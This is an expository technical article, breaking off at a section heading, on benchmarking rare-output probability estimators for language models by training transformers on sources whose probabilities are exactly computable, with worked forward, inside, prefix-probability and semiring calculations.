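# Sequence models trained on sources with exactly computable probabilities, as tests for rare-output estimators

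## What a rare output is and why its true probability is hard to find

A language model is a computer program that takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and gives a probability for each token that could come next. Most current models are transformers, a kind of neural network that takes the whole preceding sequence as input at every step. Rare-output estimation is the problem of finding how often a model produces a specified kind of output that may not appear even once in millions of runs. Researchers have proposed several methods since 2024. To test a method, they need a case where they already know the right answer, which nobody knows for an ordinary language model. One remedy is to train a small transformer on text from a random process simple enough that its probabilities can be calculated exactly.

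### Strings and events

The next-token probabilities fix the probability of every whole string. Take the probability of the first token, multiply by that of the second given the first, and carry on to the end:

p(x₁ x₂ … x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁ … x_{T−1})

An event is a set of strings or, equivalently, a test that each string passes or fails. Its probability is the sum of the probabilities of the strings that pass. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, applied this view to a small model that writes children's stories. They asked, among other questions, how often its stories are very hard to read, as measured by a standard readability formula.

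Rarity matters for events, meaning sets of strings, rather than for single strings, because almost any particular hundred-token story has a minute probability, even an ordinary one. Computing the probability of a given string is easy, since the model supplies every factor in the product. An event's probability is harder to find because it is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings in the event. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that even GPT-2 Small, an old and modest model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, has about 10⁴⁷ possible outputs of length ten, which is too many to go through one by one.

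Small probabilities matter partly because models are used at large scale. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day, at which a behaviour with probability 10⁻⁶ would occur about 2,500 times daily. Small probabilities also matter because inputs can change after training. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, worry mainly about inputs that almost never occur in training but become common later, for instance because an attacker writes them on purpose.

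### Two places for the randomness

Wu and Hilton draw the *input* at random and choose the model's output deterministically, as the next token with the highest score (the "argmax"). The event is that this token is some chosen target. In their experiments, the input came from one of eight simple distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters or English words in no particular order.

A token is rare here if the model seldom ranks it first, and its probability is the fraction of inputs on which it does. If the model gives a token a 1% chance after every input but always ranks another token higher, that token's probability in this setting is exactly zero. Another token might get almost no probability on nearly all inputs but rank first on one input in a billion, which makes its probability one in a billion. The quantity depends on how often unusual inputs occur and has little to do with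 how much probability the model usually gives the token.

The other setting fixes the prompt and samples the *response*, token by token, from the model's own probabilities. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use this setting to estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful response to a given query. They put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. When they always took the top-scoring token, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer, but when they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74.0% got at least one. Checking only the top-scoring answer can therefore miss harmful responses that the model sometimes gives. Dorman and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues also work in this setting.

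Mathematically, there is little difference between a random input and a sampled response. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, remarked that one can treat a sampled response as the output of a deterministic model whose input includes random bits. The difference matters in practice because it determines which probabilities an investigator knows. When the input is random, the investigator chose its distribution and knows it exactly, but doesn't know which inputs trigger the target. When the response is sampled, the distribution comes from the network itself.

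### What plain sampling costs

The obvious method is to run the model n times, count the hits and divide by n. If the event has probability p, the expected number of hits is np and the standard deviation of the count is close to √(np). Dividing one by the other gives the relative standard error:

relative error ≈ 1/√(np)

This formula depends only on the expected number of hits. For any event, a hundred hits give an error of about 10%, and ten thousand give 1%. At p = 10⁻⁹, a hundred hits take about 10¹¹ samples, and an event ten times rarer takes ten times as many. In the sampled-response setting, each sample is a whole response rather than a single call to the model.

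The chance of no hits is about e^(−np), so the method mostly returns zero when np is well below one. A zero still supports an upper bound of roughly 3/n at 95% confidence, but as Wu and Hilton note, it can't be used to distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

### Reference values by brute force

Testing an estimator that aims to improve on plain sampling requires a ground truth to compare its estimates with. Wu and Hilton obtained theirs by plain sampling with a far larger budget. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and ran 2³² random inputs (about 4.3 billion) for each pairing of a model with an input distribution. One run measures the probabilities of all the target tokens, because each input adds one to the count of the token the model ranks highest. They then picked 256 target tokens at random from those with measured probabilities between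 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. For the hexadecimal inputs, the two larger models had only 159 and 135 such tokens, so Wu and Hilton used all of those tokens. The estimators under test, which searched for triggering inputs or extrapolated from the model's internal activations, were limited to about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls.

Across 24 pairings, this comes to about 10¹¹ model calls, which is feasible only because the models are tiny. The design is sensible and works for most of the range, but it is weak at the bottom end. Parulekar and Liu (2026) reused the same reference values in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and calculated how noisy they are. The table follows their formula and adds the number of samples needed for 10% accuracy.

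| True probability | Expected hits in 2³² samples | Relative error of the reference | Samples needed for 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 42,950 | 0.5% | 10⁷ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4,295 | 1.5% | 10⁸ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 429 | 4.8% | 10⁹ |
| 10⁻⁸ | 43 | 15% | 10¹⁰ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 4.3 | 48% | 10¹¹ |

With 4.3 expected hits, the reference has an error of 48%. The hit count approximately follows a Poisson distribution, as is usual for rare independent events. About one time in five, the count is two or fewer, which puts the reference at less than half the true value. The reference is at least 1.6 times the true value when the count is seven or more, which happens about one time in seven.

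Choosing targets by their *measured* probability adds a bias on top of the noise. A token needs at least five hits to clear the 10⁻⁹ threshold. A token whose true probability is only 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ gets that many about 7% of the time, and its reference value is then more than double its true probability. Tokens with true probabilities just above the threshold are left out when they happen to get fewer than five hits. The benchmark's lowest reference values therefore include too many overestimates.

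By Parulekar and Liu's counts, 1,310 of the 5,926 targets in their evaluation have fewer than 20 hits, so the relative error for each is more than about 22%.

Noise in the reference probabilities is only a limited problem for current estimators. Parulekar and Liu estimate that the noise in the rarest references is no more than about 0.19 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, while the errors of the two estimators they examined closely vary from token to token by between 0.6 and 3.1 on the same scale. An estimator that is wrong by a factor of thirty therefore looks bad against any of these references. But when they dropped the targets with the fewest hits, one of their comparisons between the two estimators no longer uniformly favoured the same one. The noise will also matter more as methods improve, because at a probability of 10⁻⁹ an estimator with a true error of 10% would be hard to distinguish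 from one with an error of 40%.

When responses are sampled, the reference probabilities often rest on even fewer hits. Angell and colleagues use 10,000 samples per query, so a harmful response with probability 10⁻⁴ has one expected hit. Liu and colleagues drew 1,048,576 samples to get a reference of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ for one of their events, which corresponds to 13 hits and an uncertainty of about 28%. They report an error of 1.0% against this reference for one version of their method and 10.5% for a rival. Both errors are well within the reference's uncertainty, so the difference between them is almost no evidence about which method is closer to the true probability. Dorman and colleagues generated 4.2 million stories by direct sampling and still found many empty bins in the tails of their histograms.

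Yang and colleagues make much the same complaint about earlier work. They therefore designed more than 300 events, with probabilities down to 10⁻⁹, for which they could get reliable reference values independently of the method under test. This is a real improvement, though the reference values are still estimates.

### A source with known probabilities

Another approach is to train the model on text generated by a random process, called the source, whose probabilities can be computed exactly. The source might be a hidden Markov model, which moves at random among a few unseen states and emits a token at each step according to its current state. It might also be a probabilistic automaton, which is closely related to a hidden Markov model, or a probabilistic grammar, which builds sentences by applying rewriting rules at random.

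Yang and colleagues express the probability that an event will eventually occur, given the text so far, as a weighted average of the same probability one token later. In principle, one could compute it by working backwards from the end of the string. But a transformer may make different predictions after every different beginning, so the number of cases grows exponentially with the string's length. Hidden Markov models, which are among the simplest of these sources, are tractable because their future depends only on the current state, so the calculation can group all the beginnings that lead to the same state.

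Dorman and colleagues considered a similar approach, a "fully solvable toy problem", but decided against it because it would oversimplify and lack practical relevance. That seems fair for a practical guide aimed at people who work on real models. When testing estimators, though, having a known answer justifies giving up a good deal of realism. There appears to be no published benchmark that combines an exactly solvable source, a transformer trained on it, and scored estimators of rare outputs.

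Let p_S(E) be the probability of a rare event E under the source, p_M(E) its probability under the trained model, and p̂(E) an estimator's output. The estimator is applied to the trained model, so its target is p_M(E), but the exact calculation gives p_S(E). Because training is never perfect, these two probabilities can differ.

The usual measure of the distance between them comes from information theory. The *entropy* of the source is the average of −log p_S(x) over strings x that the source generates, and it measures how unpredictable the source is even to someone who knows it completely. The *cross-entropy* of the model is the average of −log p_M(x) over those same strings. This is the loss that training tries to reduce. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is the difference:

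entropy: H(p_S) = −Σ p_S(x) log p_S(x)

cross-entropy: H(p_S, p_M) = −Σ p_S(x) log p_M(x)

KL divergence: KL(p_S ‖ p_M) = H(p_S, p_M) − H(p_S) = Σ p_S(x) log [p_S(x) / p_M(x)]

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. It equals the loss gap, the amount by which the model's loss exceeds the lowest loss any model could reach.

Suppose a source has two outcomes with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, and a trained model gives them probabilities 0.999 and 0.001. In nats (the unit for natural logarithms), the entropy is 0.0560, the cross-entropy is 0.0701, and the KL divergence, which is the difference between them, is 0.0141. The model makes the uncommon outcome ten times too rare, but this raises its loss by only 0.0141 nats. If the uncommon outcome had probability 10⁻⁹ and the model again made it ten times too rare, the increase would be about 1.4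 × 10⁻⁹ nats, too small to detect during training.

So a source with exactly computable probabilities does not by itself give the trained model's rare-event probabilities. Its usefulness depends on how a model trained on it can test estimators of rare outputs, and on how far that model departs from the source, especially on the rare events the estimators are meant to measure.

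## Computing exact probabilities of strings and rare events

Grouping all partial sequences that end in the same state makes exact calculation possible for hidden Markov models. The same idea works for probabilistic finite automata and, in modified form, for probabilistic context-free grammars.

### Hidden Markov models and the forward algorithm

A hidden Markov model has a finite set of states and three sets of probabilities: π(s) for starting in state s, e(x | s) for emitting token x while in state s, and m(s′ | s) for moving from s to s′. At each step the process emits a token and then moves.

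The following two-state source is small enough to work through by hand. It starts in a calm state C and occasionally moves to an alarm state A.

| State | Emits a | Emits b | Emits x | Moves to C | Moves to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (calm) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| A (alarm) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the alarm state emits x, and the process can't be in that state at the first token. Any string that begins with x is therefore a structural zero, meaning the source can never produce it. Every other string of a's, b's and x's has positive probability.

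To find the probability of a given string, one could list every sequence of states that might have produced it, but a string of 100 tokens has 2⁹⁹ such sequences. The forward algorithm avoids the list. It keeps one number per state, α_t(s), which is the probability that the process emits the first t tokens of the string and is in state s when it emits the t-th:

α₁(s) = π(s) e(x₁ | s)

α_t(s) = e(x_t | s) × Σ_r α_{t−1}(r) m(s | r)

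p_S(x₁ … x_T) = Σ_s α_T(s)

With n states, each token costs about n² multiplications, so the whole string costs about Tn². Here is the calculation for "axxa".

| Token read | α(C) | α(A) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| x | 0 | 0.0018 | 0.0018 |
| x | 0 | 0.00018 | 0.00018 |
| a | 0.000081 | 0.000045 | 0.000126 |

In the second row, the process has to move to A (0.01) and emit x (0.2), which gives 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.0018. In the last row it is equally likely to have gone back to C or stayed in A, and either state can emit the final a. The answer is 1.26 × 10⁻⁴.

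Each sum in the right-hand column is a *prefix probability*, the probability that the process begins with the tokens read so far. Dividing a sum by the one before it gives an exact next-token probability. After "axx", for example, the next token is a with probability 0.000126 / 0.00018 = 0.7. A transformer is trained to approximate these next-token probabilities, and the sums give them exactly at every position of every string the source can produce.

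Long strings cause a numerical problem. Every token multiplies the running total by a factor below one, and standard 64-bit numbers start to lose precision below about 10⁻³⁰⁸ and soon after that turn into zero. If the tokens have a typical probability of 0.1, this happens after some 300 of them. Programs therefore store logarithms. Multiplying probabilities becomes adding logarithms, and to add two probabilities with logarithms u and v, where u is the larger, one uses

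log(eᵘ + eᵛ) = u + log(1 + e^(v−u))

which never forms the tiny numbers themselves.

### Probabilistic finite automata

A probabilistic finite automaton also has finitely many states, but it emits a token on each transition, so each transition has both a token and a weight. The definition in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues, 2026) also gives each state a stopping probability. For each state, the stopping probability and the weights of the outgoing transitions must sum to one. A path's probability is the product of the weights along it and the stopping probability at its end, and a string's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that spell it.

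You can turn any hidden Markov model into an automaton by merging each emission with the state transition that follows it. In the two-state example, C emits a and stays in C with weight 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891, and emits a and moves to A with weight 0.009. The full automaton has ten such transitions. The forward algorithm works on it with almost no change.

An automaton is *deterministic* if it has a single starting state and no state has two transitions with the same token. A string then has at most one path, so its probability is the product of the probabilities along that path, and the string so far determines the current state. The two-state example isn't deterministic, because an "a" from the calm state may lead to either state. The exact probability that the next token is x is 0.002 after "a", 0.00255 after "aa" and 0.00270 after "aaa", and it keeps rising towards about 0.00275 as the run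 of a's gets longer. This two-state source therefore has infinitely many next-token distributions, whereas a deterministic source with finitely many states has only finitely many.

The probabilities of all finite strings can sum to less than one even when every next-symbol distribution is valid. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a coin whose first toss is fair. If it lands heads, it lands heads forever. If it lands tails, then after each toss it either lands tails again or the sequence ends, with equal probability. The finite strings have a total probability of only ½, because the other half belongs to the endless sequence of heads. An automaton loses probability in this way whenever it can reach a state from which it can never stop. The two-state example is an extreme case because its stopping probability is zero everywhere.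 The remedy is to fix a length T and consider only the first T tokens, because the probabilities of all possible sequences of those tokens sum to one.

### Grammars: the inside algorithm and prefix probabilities

A probabilistic context-free grammar can nest phrases inside phrases to any depth, which no finite-state source can do. *A Fast Algorithm for Computing Prefix Probabilities* (Nowak and Cotterell, 2023) defines such a grammar by a set of tokens, a set of *nonterminals* (placeholders such as "noun phrase"), a start symbol S, and rules that replace a nonterminal with a sequence of tokens and nonterminals. The probabilities of the rules for each nonterminal add up to one. A *derivation* starts from S and applies rules until only tokens remain, forming a tree. The tree's probability is the product of the probabilities of the rules used, and a string's probability is the sum of the probabilities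 of all its trees.

Suppose a grammar has two rules: S becomes S S with probability 0.4, and a with probability 0.6. It produces strings of a's. The string "aaa" has two parse trees, because the second split can be on the left or the right. Each tree has probability 0.4² × 0.6³ = 0.03456, so the string has probability 0.06912. A string of 25 a's has about 1.3 trillion trees.

The inside algorithm does for trees what the forward algorithm does for paths. It assumes that each rule produces either two nonterminals or one token, and any grammar can take this form after some rewriting. Let β(i, X, k) be the probability that nonterminal X produces exactly the tokens from position i+1 to position k. Then

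β(k, X, k+1) = p(X → w_{k+1})

β(i, X, k) = Σ_{Y,Z} p(X → Y Z) × Σ_j β(i, Y, j) β(j, Z, k)

where j runs over the places at which the stretch of text can split. The algorithm fills in short stretches first. In the small grammar a single a has β = 0.6, a pair has 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144, and the triple has 0.4 × (0.6 × 0.144 + 0.144 × 0.6) = 0.06912, as before.

This gives the probability of a complete string, but a language model predicts the next token of an incomplete one. Speech recognisers needed next-word probabilities, so Jelinek and Lafferty addressed this problem in *Computation of the Probability of Initial Substring Generation by Stochastic Context-Free Grammars*. They had to sum the probabilities of the infinitely many strings that begin with a given prefix. A derivation may also apply rules any number of times at the left edge of the tree before producing the first token, as when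 S becomes S S and the left S becomes S S again.

Their solution handles the left edge in closed form. Let P be the matrix whose entry for X and Y is the probability that one rule application to X puts Y at the left edge. The total over any number of applications is a geometric series of matrices:

P* = I + P + P² + … = (I − P)⁻¹

In any tree there is a lowest phrase that contains the whole prefix. If the prefix has more than one token, the left part of that phrase, Y, ends somewhere inside the prefix, and its right part, Z, covers the remainder and may run on past it. This gives a recursion for π(i, X, k), the probability that X produces a string *beginning* with tokens i+1 to k:

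π(k, X, k+1) = Σ_Y P*(X, Y) × p(Y → w_{k+1})

π(i, X, k) = Σ_{Y,Z} ξ(YZ | X) × Σ_j β(i, Y, j) π(j, Z, k)

where ξ(YZ | X) = Σ_{X′} P*(X, X′) p(X′ → Y Z).

For the small grammar, P is the number 0.4, and P* is 1/0.6 = 1.667. The prefix "a" has probability 1.667 × 0.6 = 1, since every string begins with a. The prefix "aa" has probability 1.667 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.4, which is also the probability that the string is longer than one token. The prefix "aaa" has probability 0.256, so after "aa" the next token is another a with probability 0.256 / 0.4 = 0.64, and otherwise the string ends.

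Stolcke (1993), in *An Efficient Probabilistic Context-Free Parsing Algorithm that Computes Prefix Probabilities*, computes the same quantities with a different algorithm, which reads the string from left to right and accepts rules of any form. It tracks every partly completed rule that fits the text so far and attaches two probabilities to each. The *forward* probability covers everything from the start of the string and generalises the α of hidden Markov models. The *inner* probability covers only the text the rule itself has produced. The algorithm predicts which rules could come next, matches them against the next token, and completes those that are fully matched. Left-edge loops reappear in the prediction step, and Stolcke removes them with the same matrix inverse.

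The table compares running times for a string of N tokens, leaving out constant factors. The variable n is the number of states for the hidden Markov model and the number of nonterminals for the grammars.

| Algorithm | Result | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | String and all its prefixes | Nn² |
| Inside | Complete string | N³n³ |
| Jelinek and Lafferty | All prefixes | N³n³ + n⁴ |
| Stolcke | All prefixes | N³n³ |
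| Nowak and Cotterell | All prefixes | N²n³ + N³n² |

Nowak and Cotterell's algorithm is faster because it regroups the sums so that partial results can be stored and reused. For 25 tokens and 100 nonterminals, its operation count is about a twentieth of Jelinek and Lafferty's. Roark, in *Probabilistic top-down parsing and language modeling*, objected that matrix inversion confines the exact methods to grammars with few nonterminals, but a few hundred is no longer an obstacle. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Transparency at the Source*, used Stolcke's method to compute exact next-token probabilities for a grammar with 718 nonterminals and 2.5 million rules, derived from a large collection of books. They also limited their sentences to between 6 and 25 tokens. If the generator discards sentences outside this range, the true source is the grammar conditional on length, and each retained sentence's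 probability has to be divided by the probability of a permitted length.

Grammars can also leak probability to derivations that never finish. Suppose the small grammar splits with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4. The probability q that a derivation finishes satisfies q = 0.4 + 0.6q², because S either becomes a token at once or becomes two symbols that must both finish. The smaller solution, q = 2/3, is the relevant one. A third of derivations therefore never finish, and the finite strings have a total probability of only 2/3. A grammar that doesn't leak is called *tight*. Broadly, a grammar leaks when each nonterminal produces more than one new nonterminal on average, which in this example means a splitting probability above ½.

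The defect is easy to miss because the rule probabilities still add up to one. The prefix recursion also assumes a tight grammar. In the leaking version, it returns 1 for the prefix "a", although only two thirds of the probability belongs to finite strings. Grammars estimated by counting how often each rule occurs in a collection of parsed sentences are always tight, as Roark notes. A grammar written by hand for an experiment may not be, so it needs checking.

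### From strings to events

The forward algorithm handles one string at a time, but an event may contain a vast number of strings. Many events, called finite-state events, have a recogniser, which is a machine with a few states that reads the string once and ends in an accepting state exactly when the string belongs to the event. For such an event, one can run the source and the recogniser in parallel and treat each pair of their states as a single state of a larger process.

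Take the event that "xx" occurs somewhere in the first four tokens of the two-state example. The recogniser needs three states: the last token was not x, the last token was a lone x, and "xx" has already occurred. It stays in the last of these for good. Let u_t(s, q) be the probability that, just before token t, the source is in state s and the recogniser in state q. If δ(q, x) is the state that the recogniser enters when it reads x in state q, then

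u_{t+1}(s′, q′) = Σ u_t(s, q) e(x | s) m(s′ | s)

where the sum runs over all s, q and x with δ(q, x) = q′. The string itself has dropped out, because the sum covers every token at every step. After the last token, one adds up the entries in which the recogniser accepts.

| Just before token | C, no x last | A, no x last | C, one x last | A, one x last | "xx" seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
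| 2 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9841 | 0.0139 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.981209 | 0.015811 | 0.00139 | 0.00139 | 0.0002 |
| 5 | 0.979653 | 0.016706 | 0.001581 | 0.001581 | 0.000478 |

The last entry of the last row is the answer, 4.78 × 10⁻⁴. A direct calculation confirms it. The pair "xx" fills positions 2 and 3 with probability 2.00 × 10⁻⁴ and positions 3 and 4 with probability 2.98 × 10⁻⁴. Their sum double-counts the strings with x in all three positions, which have probability 0.20 × 10⁻⁴, so the total is (2.00 + 2.98 − 0.20) × 10⁻⁴ = 4.78 × 10⁻⁴.

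A nondeterministic recogniser that could start matching "xx" at any position would count some strings more than once. It would have two accepting paths for "axxx", for example, and the sum would come to 4.98 × 10⁻⁴. This is the expected number of occurrences of "xx", which exceeds the probability of at least one. For a correct probability, the recogniser must have only one accepting path for each string in the event, which a deterministic machine guarantees. Expected counts are sometimes easier to compute, and they always give an upper bound on the probability of at least one occurrence. For grammars, Stolcke and Segal (1994), in *Precise n-gram Probabilities from Stochastic Context-free Grammars*, compute the expected number of occurrences of a short substring by solving systems of linear equations.

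Another hazard is computing a rare event's probability as one minus the probability of everything else. Standard 64-bit arithmetic carries about 16 digits, so this subtraction leaves about seven reliable digits for an event with probability 10⁻⁹ and none for one with probability 10⁻¹⁷. Adding up the event's own probability directly, as the table does, avoids the problem.

The two-state example supplies events of almost any rarity. Consider the event that tokens 2 to k+1 are all x. The process must move to the alarm state after the first token (0.01) and emit an x (0.2), and then, k−1 more times, stay in the alarm state and emit another x (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1):

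p_S(E_k) = 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.1^(k−1) = 2 × 10^−(k+2)

Each added x makes the event exactly ten times rarer. With k = 7 the probability is 2 × 10⁻⁹, and plain sampling would need 5 × 10¹⁰ strings to estimate it to within 10%. With k = 17 it is 2 × 10⁻¹⁹, which is far too small to estimate by plain sampling but just as easy to compute exactly.

Computing the probability of an event that can happen anywhere in a text takes only a little more work. A recogniser for "seven x's in a row, somewhere in the first 100 tokens" needs eight states, so the combined process has sixteen. The event's probability is about 3.25 × 10⁻⁷. For a text of T tokens, with n source states, r recogniser states and V different tokens, the calculation takes about T × n² × r × V steps, so a laptop can easily handle a source and a recogniser with a few dozen states each.

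### Counting occurrences and sampling from inside an event

Snæbjarnarson and colleagues use what they call the binning semiring both to determine how often something happens in a string and to obtain examples of strings in which it happens. They built it for experiments on learning, which needed training corpora that used a chosen transition an exact number of times.

Ordinary path calculations only multiply weights along a path and add weights across paths. A *semiring* is any system with an addition and a multiplication that follow the familiar rules but need not allow subtraction or division. Algorithms that rely only on those rules still work when the weights are something other than ordinary numbers, such as the vectors used here.

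One first chooses the transitions to count and a highest count R. Every weight w then becomes a vector with R+1 entries, numbered from 0 to R. A transition that counts becomes (0, w, 0, …), and any other becomes (w, 0, 0, …), so the position of w records how many occurrences have just happened. To merge two sets of paths, one adds their vectors entry by entry. To continue one path with another, one combines their vectors as follows:

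(v ⊗ u)_n = Σ_{j=0}^{n} v_j u_{n−j}  for n < R

Entry n therefore collects every way the two parts can have n occurrences in total, and the last entry collects every combination that adds up to R or more.

The program now works backwards from the end of the string and computes, for each state, the sum over all ways of finishing. With ordinary weights this sum would be a single probability, but Snæbjarnarson and colleagues prove that with vectors it is the exact distribution of the number of occurrences still to come. The table gives the result for the two-state example, counting x's with R = 2. Each bracket lists the probabilities of no further x, exactly one, and two or more.

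| Tokens left | Starting from C | Starting from A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0.2, 0) |
| 2 | (0.998, 0.002, 0) | (0.72, 0.26, 0.02) |
| 3 | (0.99522, 0.00458, 0.0002) | (0.6872, 0.2766, 0.0362) |
| 4 | (0.99214, 0.00730, 0.00056) | (0.67297, 0.28071, 0.04632) |

Each row follows from the one above. For example, the next token from state C cannot be x, so the C vector for four tokens is 0.99 times the C vector for three plus 0.01 times the A vector for three. A four-token string contains at least two x's with probability 5.6 × 10⁻⁴, slightly more than the 4.78 × 10⁻⁴ for "xx", because strings such as "axax" also count.

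The length is fixed here, so the calculation ends after four rows. An automaton that decides for itself when to stop may go round a loop any number of times, and the sum then has infinitely many terms. For an ordinary weight v below one, the total is the geometric series v* = 1/(1 − v). Snæbjarnarson and colleagues derive the equivalent for vectors, which one can solve an entry at a time: (v*)₀ = 1/(1 − v₀), and for 0 < n < R,

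(v*)_n = (v*)₀ × Σ_{j=1}^{n} v_j (v*)_{n−j}

A similar formula gives the last entry.

The backward vectors can also be used to sample only strings in the event. Suppose the event is that a four-token string contains at least two x's. At each step, the sampler multiplies each transition's probability by the probability that the string will meet the requirement after that transition. After the first token of the two-state example, the weight for staying in C is 0.99 × 0.0002 = 0.000198, and the weight for moving to A, the alarm state, is 0.01 × 0.0362 = 0.000362. The sampler therefore moves to A with probability 0.65, compared with 0.01 for the unconditioned source. Once there, it emits an x with probability 0.78 instead of 0.2. The sampled strings follow exactly the source's distribution conditional on the event, and the sampler discards none of them.

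Another way to get conditional samples is to draw ordinary strings from the source and keep those in which the event occurs. For the event of seven x's in tokens 2 to 8, this would take 500 million draws, on average, for each string kept. Sampling directly from the source's exact conditional distribution avoids these draws, and the samples can also help to measure how often a trained model produces the same event.

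The method also works for a whole corpus. If Z is the vector of counts for one string, combining K copies of Z gives the distribution of the total over K independent strings. To produce a corpus with exactly N occurrences, the program draws each string's share of N in turn, conditional on the shares already drawn. It then draws each string conditional on its share.

For an automaton with |Q| states, preparing the vectors takes about |Q|³N² steps. Each string then takes steps proportional to its length ℓ, and the whole corpus takes about (|Q|³ + K)N² + Kℓ. The traditional approach, which builds a separate recogniser for each possible count and combines it with the source, takes about |Q|³N⁴. The vectors are faster because a count can only go up, so the program doesn't have to treat "state C with three occurrences so far" as a separate state. A fast Fourier transform would reduce N² to N log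 N, but it causes numerical underflow at large counts, so Snæbjarnarson and colleagues work with logarithms instead. They report that the method is about a hundred times faster than rejection sampling.

The method counts *transitions*, and in a nondeterministic source a string doesn't reveal which transitions produced it. Counting x's still works, because every path for a given string emits the same x's. Counting visits to the alarm state would describe the hidden path, so no test on the text alone could check it. To count a pattern such as "xx", which is not a single transition of the source, one can combine the source with a recogniser and count the transitions that complete the pattern. Setting R = 1 then gives the probability that the pattern occurs at least once, and the sampler draws strings that contain it.

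### Events under a grammar

The same pairing works for grammars, through a classic result known as the Bar-Hillel construction. Pasti, Opedal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intersection of Context-Free and Regular Languages*, set out its weighted form. From a grammar and a recogniser it makes a new grammar whose nonterminals are triples (q, X, q′), meaning "X produces a string that takes the recogniser from state q to state q′". A rule X → Y Z with probability w turns into a family of rules

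(q, X, q″) → (q, Y, q′) (q′, Z, q″)

with the same weight w, one for each choice of the three recogniser states. A token is allowed only where the recogniser has a matching transition. The new grammar gives each string in the event its original probability and gives every other string zero, so the total over all its strings is p_S(E).

The small grammar of a's can show how this works. Take the event that the string has an even number of tokens, and let *even* and *odd* be the probabilities of the two cases. A string of even length comes from two even parts or two odd parts. One of odd length is either a single token or a mixed pair:

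even = 0.4 × (even² + odd²)

odd = 0.6 + 0.4 × 2 × even × odd

The solution is even = 0.25 and odd = 0.75. Nesting makes these equations quadratic, whereas those for an automaton are linear. Their solutions generally aren't simple fractions, but a program can approximate them to any precision by repeated substitution. The totals also allow conditional sampling. To draw a string of even length, one splits S into two odd-length parts with probability 0.9 or two even-length parts with probability 0.1, then expands each part in the same way.

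The main practical obstacle is the size of the resulting grammar. A recogniser with r states turns each rule with two nonterminals into r³ rules. Jumelet and Zuidema's grammar has 272,000 such rules, so an eight-state recogniser for seven identical tokens in a row would produce about 139 million. A program can delete the many rules that can never take part in a complete derivation.

Recognisers sometimes include transitions that read no token, and the original construction ignores every path that uses one. This problem prompted Pasti and colleagues' paper. In their example, the grammar and the automaton both accept "The many cyclists", yet the combined grammar produces nothing. An event probability computed this way would be too low, with no warning. Their version fixes the problem and keeps the grammar's size at the same order of magnitude.

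### Where exact computation stops

No finite recogniser can check that brackets balance at any depth, or that the second half of a string of any length repeats the first, because both tasks need unlimited memory. Fixing the length makes every event finite-state, since there are then only finitely many strings, but the recogniser may be enormous. Comparing the number of a's with the number of b's in T tokens takes only a counter with 2T+1 values, and a readability score that depends only on the numbers of words, sentences and syllables takes a few such counters. But a recogniser that compares the two halves of a 40-token string over three letters must store the whole first half, for which there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possibilities. Nobody knows how to write a recogniser for an event like "the response is harmful", whose probability Angell and colleagues estimate.

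The probability of balanced brackets can still be computed exactly if the *source* is finite-state. The Bar-Hillel construction combines a grammar with a finite-state model, and either can be the source. The event can therefore be described by a grammar and the source by a hidden Markov model, provided that the grammar has only one tree per string. When the source and the event are both context-free grammars, no algorithm can compute p_S(E) in every case. Such an algorithm would also decide whether any two context-free grammars have a string in common, since p_S(E) is non-zero exactly when they do, and that problem is undecidable. In *On the Computation of Distances for Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars*, de la Higuera, Scicluna and Nederhof (2014) use the same argument to show that no algorithm can compute the probability that two grammars, run independently, produce the same string.

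Finding the single most probable string is also hard, even when adding up the probability of a whole event is easy. For an automaton or a hidden Markov model the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. The difficulty is that each string's probability is a sum over hidden paths, but the goal is a maximum over strings, and a program can't merge paths early without knowing which string is most probable. In a deterministic automaton each string has only one path, so there is nothing to sum and the problem is easy. For grammars, de la Higuera and colleagues show that the most probable string is computable. One can go through the strings in order of length and stop once the total probability of all longer strings is smaller than that of the best string found so far, though this may take a very long time.

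The same difficulty affects events defined by the source's probabilities, such as "all strings less likely than 10⁻³⁰". A recogniser for such an event would have to keep track of the probability of the string it has read, which can take an unlimited number of values. For an exact answer, it is better to define rare events by what the text contains.

Comparing two whole distributions can be even harder. De la Higuera and colleagues prove that no algorithm computes the KL divergence between two arbitrary grammars, and the same holds for most other standard distances. The KL divergence between two automata is computable if both are deterministic, but not in general. A transformer is neither a grammar nor a small automaton, so although log p_S(x) and log p_M(x) are easy to compute for any one string, one has to estimate the transformer's KL divergence from the source by averaging log p_S(x) −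 log p_M(x) over strings sampled from the source.

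## Whether the source's probability can stand in for the trained model's

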